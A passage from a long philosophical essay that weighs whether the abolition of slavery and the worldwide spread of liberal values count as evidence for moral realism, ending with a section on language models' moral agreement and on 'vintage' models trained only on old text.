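where $v$ is how much its members value abolition, $s$ is the income from slavery they would lose, $c$ is the cost of taking part, and $\Delta$ is how much their support raises the chance of success. Suppose $v$ is 5 and both $s$ and $c$ are 1. A weak group that can raise the chance of success by only 0.1 faces a threshold of 11 and stays out. If the same people grow rich enough to raise it by 0.5, the threshold falls to 3 and they join. Industrialization could thus have produced a movement by giving power to people who already disliked slavery. That would help to explain why the arguments of Gregory and Yu had so little effect.

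### How the ban spread

Brown dates the international campaign from 1815, when Napoleon's defeat left Britain the strongest power in the world. The campaign began with treaties. In 1817 Spain agreed to end its slave trade within three years, and Britain paid it £400,000. Portugal and the Netherlands signed treaties at about the same time. Courts with judges from Britain and the other signatory decided whether ships seized by naval patrols were slavers. Spanish traders nevertheless carried Africans to Cuba until the 1860s.

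The patrols themselves stopped only a small part of the trade. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* reports that the navy released nearly 200,000 people, about one in sixteen of those whom slavers took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. Eltis estimated that traders landed about 2.25 million Africans in the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and would have landed 290,000 more without British pressure of any kind. On those figures, British pressure reduced the trade by about 11%. Davis thought Eltis undervalued the longer-term effects, such as Britain's encouragement of antislavery movements abroad.

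British politicians had several chances to stop funding the naval patrols against the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes work by the economic historians Gwee and Tan, who found that the patrols occupied more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. They also analyzed parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology best explained support for keeping them.

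Britain also used force on land. In 1851 it attacked Lagos, a major slaving port in what is now Nigeria, and replaced the ruler with a rival who promised to end the trade. European governments later cited the suppression of slavery to justify conquering much of Africa, though colonial officials often tolerated slavery once they were in charge. Slavery remained legal until 1928 in the interior of Sierra Leone, which was a British protectorate.

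Other countries abolished slavery without being threatened. Chile did so in 1823 and Mexico in 1829, before Britain had freed its own slaves. Both had recently fought for independence in the name of liberty and had relatively few slaves. The antislavery campaign was also an example to other reformers. *From Transnational Movement to Global Memory* (van den Elzen, 2025) calls it in many ways the cradle of nineteenth-century reform, and reformers kept returning to its memory.

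### Three countries

Denmark acted before Britain. In 1792 its government announced that Danish subjects would be banned from trading in slaves from the start of 1803. No foreign power had demanded this, and Denmark had no mass movement against the trade. The main sponsor, the finance minister Ernst Schimmelmann, owned plantations himself. His commission had followed the debate in London and expected Britain to ban the trade soon, so although Denmark chose freely, its decision was not fully independent. The ban left slavery itself in place until 1848, when enslaved people on the Caribbean island of St. Croix revolted and the governor declared them free on the spot.

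Brazil ended the slave trade under duress. It had promised Britain by treaty in the 1820s to do so, and a law of 1831 declared newly imported Africans free, but officials rarely enforced it. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* recounts that Brazil declared the treaty lapsed in 1845, and that in 1850 a British squadron began seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters, as Britain's Aberdeen Act of 1845 had authorized. Brazil passed a new law in 1850 and this time enforced it, and imports fell from tens of thousands of people a year to almost none. Some Brazilian politicians had their own reasons for ending the trade, including fear of revolt, but the timing leaves little doubt that the British navy forced the decision.

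The end of Brazilian slavery in 1888 owed much more to Brazilians themselves. In the 1880s campaigners held mass meetings, enslaved people left the plantations in large numbers, and army officers objected to hunting them down. Seyler and Silve, cited by Figueroa and Fouka, found that a district's electoral support for emancipation depended on how much it relied on slaves and how far it could replace them with immigrants. This finding is the best evidence from outside Britain for Pleasants's argument. Even so, Britain had cut off the supply of new slaves a generation earlier, and by 1888 every other country in the Americas had abolished slavery.

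In Tunisia, local and foreign motives were more evenly balanced. Its ruler, Ahmad Bey, closed the slave market in Tunis in 1841 and abolished slavery in 1846, two years before France did so in its colonies. The British consul had encouraged Ahmad Bey, who wanted British support against both the Ottoman Empire and France. But he justified abolition to religious scholars in Islamic terms, saying that owners mistreated their slaves and that many of the slaves were probably Muslims, whom it was unlawful to enslave. The scholars supported him. The British navy did not force him to act, but he probably would not have acted in 1846 without British diplomacy.

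### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

Conflicts of interest run through all these cases. In *The arc of the moral universe*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) uses such a conflict to argue that the injustice of slavery helps explain its end. As Blake (2012) summarizes the argument in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, slaves had the same basic interests as everyone else in material well-being, autonomy and dignity, and slavery was unjust because it conflicted with those interests. The same conflict made slavery hard to maintain, because slaves resisted at great cost to their owners and other people came to oppose the institution on moral grounds.

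Resistance by enslaved people mattered. The historian Simon Newman found that most people of color in Britain were already free by the time of the famous court cases of 1772 and 1778, many because they had escaped (Legal History Blog, *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain*, 2025). Tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled in late December 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. Historians still disagree about how much weight to give such revolts. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin cites economic factors, while Gelien Matthews cites the revolutionary conduct of enslaved people.

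But the injustice may add nothing to this explanation. *Just No Damned Good* raises the general difficulty that an institution is unjust because of other facts about it, and those facts always explain what happened just as well without the injustice. If we know that owners whipped people, separated families and took what they produced, we already know why the victims ran away. Leiter (2007), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, likewise argues that we have no reason to think moral facts belong in the best causal explanation of our experience.

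Cohen's defenders can reply that a more general explanation is often better. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of a square peg that won't fit into a round hole. The peg's shape explains why, and a list of the positions of its atoms would only obscure this. "Injustice" might similarly pick out what slavery, serfdom and other failed systems had in common. But this reply requires resistance to depend on injustice itself, and it seems to depend only on the interests and power of the people affected. Murderers try to escape from prison even if their punishment is just, and animals on factory farms can't organize a revolt however unjustly people treat them.

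Cohen's appeal to moral opposition is more promising, because most of the people who signed petitions had no personal interest in ending slavery. Clarkson reported that a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into the hold, seemed to horrify everyone who saw it. If viewers were recognizing an injustice, a moral fact helped to change the law. But an antirealist can say instead that they felt sympathy for people in obvious misery. These descriptions conflict only if injustice is more than the harm itself. If injustice consists in sacrificing people's basic interests in this way, Cohen is appealing to both a moral fact and interests. The antirealist can then accept the whole historical account and dispute only whether that fact is a moral one.

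Blake has other doubts. He thinks people are so good at justifying unjust institutions that we can predict almost nothing about an institution's survival from its injustice. He also points out that after emancipation, white Southerners restored many features of slavery under Jim Crow, a system of racial segregation and intimidation. The long delay before abolition supports his view. Cohen could treat injustice as a constant pressure that brings an institution down only when its supports weaken. But historians would still need economic and political explanations for why those supports weakened.

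The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon also tried to explain the timing in moral terms. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he argued that strong opposition to slavery arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and English- and French-speaking North America, because slavery in these peoples' territories was much worse than earlier slavery or slavery in Latin America. The comparison with Latin America is doubtful by one important measure. In the United States the enslaved population grew quickly by natural increase, while in Brazil deaths exceeded births and planters depended on new captives. Yet Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

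### How much each explanation accounts for

Diffusion accounts for most of the world's laws against slavery, and colonial rulers wrote those laws in much of Africa and Asia. After the First World War, the League of Nations and then the United Nations took over the campaign. But diffusion does not explain why Britain adopted the antislavery policy that it spread.

Shared conditions explain a good deal of that, and of what happened in Brazil in the 1880s. They explain much less of the worldwide ban, because countries at very different stages of development adopted it. Tunisia had hardly any industry when it abolished slavery in 1846, and neither did Saudi Arabia in 1962. Industry doesn't make slavery unworkable either. Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners and prisoners to work, many of them in modern factories.

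Chance probably shifted the date of abolition by decades. It also mattered that Britain, the country with the largest antislavery movement, had the strongest navy, since a similar movement in Denmark could not have closed the Brazilian slave trade. Industrial growth strengthened both the movement and the state, so this combination was not entirely luck. But Britain could have won its wars without the petitioners, as it had before 1787, and used its power to protect the slave trade instead.

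Truth-tracking is the hardest to assess. A treaty that a government signed for £400,000, or under threat from a British squadron, is not evidence about whether slavery is wrong. The better evidence comes from Britain, where almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, more than 250 times as many as signed petitions against it. They supported a policy that would cost them money, as we would expect if moral arguments had persuaded them. No country has restored the legal ownership of people since Britain lost the power to prevent it, which is also some evidence, because a norm that rested only on British force should have lapsed in some places. However, other governments still condemn slavery, and a state that restored it would face serious consequences, so the fact that none has done so does not prove that everyone is convinced.

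## The worldwide shift to liberal values and the argument for moral realism

Over the past few centuries, most governments have abolished slavery, banned judicial torture, given women the vote and stopped boasting of conquest. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks these changes together are evidence for moral realism, because the best explanation is that people have been learning the moral truth. He was replying to philosophers who think the causes of our moral beliefs have nothing to do with moral truth.

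### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgements that nearly everyone accepts, such as that we have a reason to stay alive and owe more to our own children than to strangers. Creatures that believed the opposite would endanger themselves and attack their young, so they would leave few descendants. Street thinks natural selection gave our ancestors basic tendencies, which other animals share, rather than finished moral judgements. These tendencies influenced what people later judged to be right. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, our considered morality would probably be different.

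This raises the same dilemma that reciprocity did. If natural selection had no connection with moral truth, our values would match that truth only by chance. In Street's view, reflection can't fix this, because we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, which have the same origin.

Realists may say instead that selection favored ancestors who could perceive moral truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street offers a rival one. She suggests that the judgement "help those who help you" works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgement benefited our ancestors because of the behavior it produced, whether or not it was true. She considers this explanation simpler and clearer, and thinks it tells us more about why people make the judgements they do.

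Her argument is most convincing for judgements that natural selection would favor. Equal respect for strangers does not seem to be one of them, and Huemer's argument relies on this.

### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses "liberalism" to mean a broad moral outlook, not a political program. Liberals in this sense hold that people are moral equals, that each individual deserves respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. His first premise is that attitudes almost everywhere have moved toward this outlook.

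| Issue | Huemer's evidence | A complication |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | In small-scale societies, people kill 10% to 30% of those who die; Europe's yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 in 1300 to about 3 | The figures for small-scale societies come from a few peoples and burial sites |
| Torture and execution | Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages; most states have since banned torture | Many states that ban torture still practice it |
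| Slavery | Every country has outlawed it | Many did so under British pressure |
| Votes for women | They spread across the world from the 1890s | Countries copied one another |
| Democracy | There were no full democracies in 1800; by 2010 about half of all countries were democracies | Many have since become less democratic |
| Empire | Britain and France lost nearly all their colonies in the twentieth century | Europeans had spent centuries acquiring them |

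The second premise is that these changes fit together. Opposition to slavery, torture and conquest follows from respect for individuals as equals. Huemer contrasts this with an invented doctrine, "schliberalism", whose followers hold the unrelated beliefs that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is fine.

Huemer then argues that biology can't explain the trend. If liberal values had always helped people reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never did, evolution explains only the illiberal values of the past, which gives us a reason to distrust those. If they began to help recently, the change came too quickly for evolution to explain it. Southern segregation laws, for example, ended in the 1960s, and it is implausible that they ended because racists had fewer children.

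A subtler biological theory is that the same genes make people more liberal when they are rich and secure. Huemer answers that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they were the ones oppressing everyone else. But the economist Robin Hanson points out in *Testing Moral Progress*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that rich societies can differ from poor ones in ways that rich people don't differ from their poor neighbors. For example, rich societies have far fewer children, even where rich and poor families within them are about the same size. Hanson thinks rising wealth fits the changes in values much better than slow moral learning does. Huemer considers a version of this theory and objects that evolution can't have prepared people for rich societies, which hardly existed until recently. His objection rules out an evolved adaptation to wealth, but liberal values could still be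 a side effect of it.

Huemer's next premise is that culture and economics don't explain the trend either. Most people oppose slavery because they grew up in a culture that opposes it, but that doesn't explain why the culture changed. Each change may have had its own local causes. For example, Abraham Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, and industry may have made slavery less useful. Huemer thinks it would be too great a coincidence if unrelated causes had also discredited torture, conquest and male-only voting at about the same time.

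Huemer concludes that people have become more liberal because liberalism is correct. In his account, human reason can grasp some moral truths, though culture and emotion interfere, and a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than the rest. They can usually improve only a little on their own society's views. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists, and later reformers went further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential positions. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely, though he does not think injustice acts on people directly.

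That mechanism would also spread fashionable mistakes. In the early twentieth century many scientists, professors and social reformers supported eugenics, and more than thirty American states passed compulsory sterilization laws. These supporters were educated, influential and ahead of public opinion, just as Huemer's reformers are. Huemer can reply that most people later rejected eugenics, but then the influence of intellectuals is not itself a sign that a society is approaching the truth.

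### The comparison with science

Huemer argues that if there are moral facts, we should expect only as much agreement about them as we find in science. He is replying to critics, who often say that societies would agree about moral facts if there were any. Early societies disagreed wildly about scientific questions. In one ancient Egyptian account the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois told of a muskrat piling mud on a turtle's back. Scientific beliefs then became more complex, and societies converged on them after they encountered the evidence. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree about the age of the Earth. Huemer sees the same three stages in ethics, from early disagreement through growing sophistication to gradual convergence.

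He also uses an analogy with science to defend beliefs that people simply inherit. He couldn't say how anyone calculated that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, but he knows it because scientists reached the figure by a reliable method. He thinks we can know that slavery is wrong in the same way, provided our culture reached that view by a reliable process.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks diffusion alone discredits a belief, but it is weaker at showing that the process was reliable. Growing sophistication is poor evidence, since astrology and theology also became more technical for centuries. Ethics also lacks a test like the search for Neptune. When a country gives women the vote, its citizens can learn what happens to wages or child mortality, but they need moral beliefs to judge whether the result is an improvement.

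Huemer partly answers this by arguing that liberalism was plausible as the moral truth before anyone looked at the trend, because it is coherent and doesn't look like a bias in favor of one's own family or tribe. That makes his argument less circular, but it also means that much of the support for liberalism comes from how plausible it seems to us, who grew up with it.

### How long the trend has lasted

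Huemer says the trend toward liberal values has lasted for millennia. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, one speaker gives up the claim that separate civilizations developed these values independently and argues instead from the countries of the West. The other replies that in about 1450 those countries went from colonizing almost nowhere to colonizing constantly. Someone making Huemer's argument in 1750 could have cited the growth of empires as the direction of moral history.

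The same is true of slavery, because the Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between 1500 and 1780. Europe's worst witch hunts also came after the Middle Ages. The changes Huemer describes are real, but most happened in the past 250 years, when the world was becoming much more closely connected, so it is less surprising that they happened together.

### Hopster's three steps

Hopster accepts that there has been a broad liberal trend, though with many exceptions, and tries to explain it without moral truths. He first argues that the changes were not independent. Campaigners against slavery and for women's rights borrowed each other's language and tactics. The American Revolution was a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired many others. If nine independent reforms each had an even chance of going the liberal way, all nine would do so only once in 512 attempts,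 but their agreement would be no coincidence if they were all parts of one movement.

This step doesn't rule out truth-tracking. Abolitionists may have turned to women's rights because they saw that the same argument applied, as people tracking a truth should. But the step leaves Huemer with much less evidence, because he now has one complicated episode instead of dozens of separate discoveries.

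Hopster's second step is that living conditions converged. Many societies became richer, healthier, better educated and more commercial, and these changes can make violence less attractive. Societies also shared experiences, above all the Second World War, which discredited open racism in much of Europe. This step too may be compatible with people tracking moral truth, if Smyth is right that schooling and security improve moral judgement, but we can't determine whether he is from a correlation between wealth and tolerance.

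The third step is that moral norms solve problems of cooperation, so societies with similar problems should end up with similar norms. Factories, migration and long-distance trade make people of different backgrounds deal with one another constantly, and equal rights may help them do so. If this fully explains the shift to liberal values, independent moral truths aren't needed to explain it, though they may still exist. This step is the least convincing of the three, because countries ran large industrial economies for decades without letting women vote, as Switzerland did until 1971.

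Hopster complains that realists can explain moral reversals only by saying that the Nazis, for example, were extremely biased, and a historian learns very little from that. He also thinks antirealists can predict that values will change when previously excluded people join the discussion. This prediction is useful, but realists can make it too, since excluded people often know facts that everyone else has overlooked.

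Hopster's strongest argument is therefore that if wars, movements and economic changes explain the trend, historians don't need moral truths to explain it as well. Critics make the same argument against Cohen. Hopster concedes that this doesn't settle whether realism is true, because there may be other reasons to be a realist. But it is a good answer to Huemer's claim that history itself supports realism.

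### Whether consistency is enough

Part of Huemer's case concerns moral reasoning. Suppose people believe they should respect the interests of their own tribe. Someone then realizes that there is no morally relevant difference between members of the tribe and outsiders, and concludes that they should respect outsiders' interests too. Huemer thinks this realization must be an intuition of a moral truth, since it is not a truth of logic.

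Hopster attributes the shift to consistency reasoning, an idea he takes from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. For example, a vegetarian might ask a friend who eats meat but condemns dog fighting what makes factory farming different. The friend can look for a difference, stop condemning dog fighting, or stop eating factory-farmed meat. Psychologists find that people dislike inconsistency and often change their beliefs to remove it, so this process needs no special access to moral facts.

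But a demand for consistency doesn't determine which belief will change. A country where only men can vote could treat the sexes alike by taking the vote away from men. Hopster admits that consistency can make people less inclusive as well as more so, and says that historical experience and social conditions determine which happens. A simpler reason reformers usually extend rights instead of abolishing them is that people who already have a right will fight to keep it.

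A realist can still ask why people came to see sex or race as irrelevant. An antirealist can answer that people tried to defend these distinctions and found that none of their reasons met even their own standards. For instance, the claim that women could not reason about politics became harder to believe once women were attending universities. In such cases people changed their moral views by learning an ordinary fact and applying values they already held.

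### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is a good test because we have dates for nearly every country. At the start of 1893, women could not vote for a national parliament anywhere (Oxford University Press, 2019). By 1963 almost all women could, under every kind of political system.

Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. They used event-history analysis, which follows each country year by year until it adopts a reform and estimates what made adoption more or less likely. They analyzed the years before and after 1930 separately. The political scientist Sasaoka (2023), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Establishment of Women's Suffrage*, a study in Japanese, lists the factors that had a statistically clear effect:

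| Factor | 1890–1930 | 1931–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Being a Western country | Adoption more likely | Adoption less likely |
| Having a national women's organization | More likely | Not on the list |
| Having a member group in the international suffrage alliance | Not on the list | More likely |
| Gaining independence within five years, before or after | More likely | More likely |
| Share of the region that had already adopted | Not on the list | More likely |
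| Number of countries in the world that had already adopted | Not on the list | More likely |

In the early period, women usually won the vote where they had organized nationally. Later, countries adopted women's suffrage when others had done so. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that people had come to take women's suffrage for granted as part of being a modern nation-state. New countries often wrote it into their first constitutions.

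Sasaoka's own analysis covers 1900 to 2000 and counts women's suffrage only where women could vote on the same terms as men. In one version, with 105 countries, each ten-point rise in the share of a region's countries that had adopted equal suffrage multiplied a country's odds of adopting it the next year by about 1.3. A second version, which compares each country only with itself at other times, multiplied the odds by about 4.6. A statistical test favored the second version, but its estimate is suspiciously large. Neither version controls separately for the passage of time, so a worldwide trend could look like countries copying their neighbors. Income per person had no consistent effect, which weakens the case for explaining suffrage by economic development.

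Other research also finds that women's suffrage often came from outside or served somebody's interests. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) calculates that a conqueror or colonial power imposed it in 28% of the countries that have it. In 44%, women won it gradually after some men already had the vote, and Teele attributes these cases to electoral competition. In *War and the political zeitgeist*, Hicks (2013) found that countries that fought foreign wars were more than twice as likely to enfranchise women afterwards, though Sasaoka reports that a later study covering 1893 to 2011 mostly found no such effect.

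Even in New Zealand, the first case, campaigners had founded their main organization in 1885 after a visit from an American temperance missionary. Women's suffrage therefore looks like a reform that one transnational movement promoted through many local campaigns and that governments later copied. The number of countries that now agree is weak evidence of how good the campaigners' arguments were, though those arguments may well have been good. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about women’s suffrage around the world* (2020) reports that none of 198 countries and territories barred women from voting because of their sex. Some of those governments rig their elections and so lose nothing by letting women vote.

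### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly approved the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Hopster treats it as the most dramatic example of agreement through negotiation, and the way it was drafted supports his view. A Canadian lawyer, John Humphrey, prepared the first draft from existing constitutions and proposals, many of them Latin American. A committee under Eleanor Roosevelt then revised it over about eighteen months.

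Some of the changes to the draft Universal Declaration of Human Rights came from argument. Hansa Mehta of India objected to "all men" in the first article because governments might take it literally, and the final text has "all human beings". The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, wanted the article to mention a Confucian idea of sympathy for others, which the English text renders as "conscience". He also persuaded the other delegates to leave out references to God and nature so that people with different beliefs could accept the text.

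The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who worked on a related UNESCO inquiry, said that its participants could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. This looks more like a compromise between people who had just lived through the same war than like delegates recognizing the same truth for similar reasons. A realist could answer that people often see that something is wrong before they can explain why, and that the delegates shared much more than a fear of another war.

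Either way, the 48 votes for the declaration amount to one joint judgement, like the verdict of a jury that has deliberated together. We trust such a verdict according to how well the jurors argued and who was on the jury. Delegates from several continents argued seriously, but most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. The Soviet Union and its allies, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained, and all of them had practices at home that the text condemned. So did several of the countries that voted for it, including the United States, which still had racial segregation.

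### Other explanations of the trend

Nathan Cofnas, who explained the Golden Rule by its usefulness to moral teachers, explains liberalism similarly. Many people support equal rights because they benefit from them. As societies grow richer and suppress violence, people also become freer to feel empathy. Cofnas thinks neither process tracks moral truth, since empathy itself evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He concludes that convergence on liberalism doesn't support moral realism, but not that realism is false.

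Some realists reply here as they do about reciprocity. Marcus Arvan argues that moral rules bind a person only to the extent that following them serves that person's overall interest. If he is right, people who adopt liberal values out of enlightened self-interest are discovering moral truth. Andrés Luco also holds that moral facts are natural facts, and that they helped cause some of the progress.

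These theories avoid Street's dilemma more easily than Huemer's does, because few doubt that people can learn what is good for them. But like reciprocity, Arvan's version leaves out the weak, because a group that can safely exploit another may have no self-interested reason to stop. It may also fail to make moral truths mind-independent, since a person's interests depend partly on what the person wants.

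Non-naturalist realists, who think moral facts are not part of the natural world, also face a contingentist challenge from 2023. It extends Street's argument, which concerns natural selection, to every contingent cause of moral belief. Wars, inventions and political alliances could have turned out differently, and our values would then have been different. If non-natural moral facts had no influence on these causes, it would be a coincidence for our values to match those facts. This version avoids Huemer's objection that evolution is too slow to explain recent moral change.

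Huemer would answer that people reliably discover mathematical facts even though those facts cause nothing. That is a fair reply to the claim that knowledge always needs a causal connection. But mathematicians in very different societies have reached the same theorems. A different outcome in the Second World War could easily have changed which moral views most people hold, though it would not have changed arithmetic.

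Hassan demands only that realists show from the history that people converged for the right reasons, since people can also converge for reasons that have nothing to do with rational debate. This seems correct, and it explains why evidence about particular campaigns is more useful than a long list of liberal countries. Sauer goes further and thinks cultural evolution explains modern moral progress without realism. On this account, societies store improved rules in their institutions and pass them on, so improvements accumulate, much as they do in tools.

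Hanson thinks values have changed, but he sees no clear sign that people disagree less about them than they did thousands of years ago. Survey data partly support him. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. The widest gap opened between rich Western countries and the rest. Countries can move apart while all becoming more liberal at different speeds, so this doesn't refute the worldwide shift to liberal values, but it does differ from the history of astronomy, in which views converged.

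### Recent reversals

Huemer's figures on democracy end in 2010, when he thought it appeared "poised to take over the globe". Democracy has since retreated. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. It estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. India accounts for about 18 of those percentage points. V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2017, a classification many Indians would reject.

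War has also become more common again. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. In Afghanistan, where women could vote when Pew made its count, the Taliban have held no elections since taking power in 2021 and have closed secondary schools to girls.

Other liberal norms, including the ban on slavery, have held up better. When Russia declared four Ukrainian regions part of its territory in 2022, 143 states voted at the United Nations to condemn the annexation and only five voted against. Russia staged referendums and claimed to be protecting the inhabitants. Alexander the Great did not need to justify his conquests this way. Most autocrats also hold elections, evidently because they think their subjects or foreign governments believe in popular consent, even if they may not believe in it themselves.

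A democratic decline of fifteen or twenty years is weak evidence against a trend that Huemer measures in centuries, and he never claimed that progress was steady. But it counts against the idea that societies keep liberal values once they have discovered them. Several of the countries where democracy has weakened, such as Hungary, are fairly rich and well educated, so neither simple truth-tracking nor simple economic development would predict a decline there. Diffusion explains the decline somewhat better, because governments have less reason to imitate liberal democracies that have lost power or prestige.

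The last great reversal is harder for Huemer to dismiss. Between the early 1920s and 1942, dictatorships replaced democracies across most of Europe, including in some countries with excellent universities and a free press. Democracy returned to western Europe mainly because the Allies won the war, with help from the Soviet Union, which was not a liberal state. If the war had ended in a stalemate and Germany had kept its empire, reform there would have depended on persuading a government that killed liberal reformers.

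## Experiments with language models

Today's leading language models, when asked whether slavery is wrong, firmly answer yes and usually give good reasons, but they didn't discover this independently. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes the abolitionists' arguments and much of what people have written about them since. They then adjust it to give more of the answers that human raters, or other models imitating human raters, approve of. Both kinds of training would lead a model to condemn slavery whether or not slavery was wrong, so its answer is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

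Asking more models adds very little evidence. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are closely related because their developers all trained them on the web, either directly or through text from other models. Galton's problem therefore applies here too, and ten models that oppose slavery don't count as ten independent discoveries, just as ten Polynesian islands with the same rule about sharing food don't.

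It can be hard to establish that a model worked independently, even when the scientific result is definite. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026).

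Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If both he and Anthropic are right, the finding could still be a genuine multiple, but part of the credit would belong to the people who chose where to look. Outsiders can't settle this without records of what the model had read and what its users had told it.

### Whether models' preferences converge

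In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred from their choices how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently and had more similar values. Shared training data would produce the same pattern, since a more capable model picks up more of what is in the data. The convergence therefore doesn't show that more capable models are better at seeing the truth, as a realist might hope. Some of the values were also strange. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States.

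Models also agree when a prompt has no correct answer, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they have discovered a truth. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

When values conflict, models agree less. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated scenarios in which a model had to favor one value over another. Twelve models from four companies gave significantly different responses to more than 70,000 of them. The researchers were looking for hard cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The differences depended partly on which company made the model, with Claude models favoring ethical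 responsibility and Gemini models favoring emotional depth. This suggests that a model's priorities depend a good deal on what its developer rewards.

### Vintage language models

In a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed "vintage" language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers could test, for example, whether a model trained on text up to 1600 could work out Newton's laws or the theory of probability. Evans also suggested training one model on Western texts and another on Chinese texts, since in 1200 each civilization had books unknown to the other. His examples of reinvention are scientific and technical, but the same method could test whether a model can reach a moral idea on its own.

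Researchers can't get the same result by telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1900. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that no prompt fully removes a model's knowledge of what came later. They trained their own family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

At its release in April 2026, talkie was the largest vintage model that its developers knew of. Levine and his co-authors trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They tried to filter out later text, but some got through, and the model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through a document misdated in the catalogue or an old book with a modern introduction.

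Influence from later periods can also enter when developers train a model to hold a conversation. The talkie team began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used Claude to grade talkie's answers and to chat with it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably shaped its behavior in anachronistic ways. After this training, an earlier version answered in bulleted lists. Such influence is a more serious problem for a study of ethics than a stray fact about Roosevelt, because a grader with modern values might reward modern moral views without anyone noticing.

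Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care at this stage. The answers they used to train their model, TypewriterLM, could contain only words from a particular source written before 1913, plus common words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote some of the questions, which people then checked. The method keeps out modern vocabulary, but someone could still select old passages that suit modern taste.

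A second tradition is harder to isolate. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text was meant to stop just before the First Opium War. The digital collections give no publication dates, so Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a reformer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the resulting text went no later than 1644, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. When Liu gave the model the Qing reign names in order up to 1840, it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

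Liu then had a modern model sort the books by date, and deleted paragraphs containing names that revealed a later date. A separate check of the new collection still found prefaces from 1914 and 1921 and at least four whole books that seem to be later than 1840. Liu also measured how poorly the new model predicted the text of Qing histories, relative to a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, whereas for modern models it hardly changed. However, the rise began in about the 1820s, where the court records in the collection end, and none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late books. A model can therefore pass such a test even if its training text contains the idea that researchers want it to rediscover.

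Old text is also scarce. A common rule for using computing power well is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The table also includes Michael Hla's GPT-1900 and the largest of the Polish models that Kocur trained on text from 1800 to 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026).

| Model | Language and intended cutoff | Training text (tokens) | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
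|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English, 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 |
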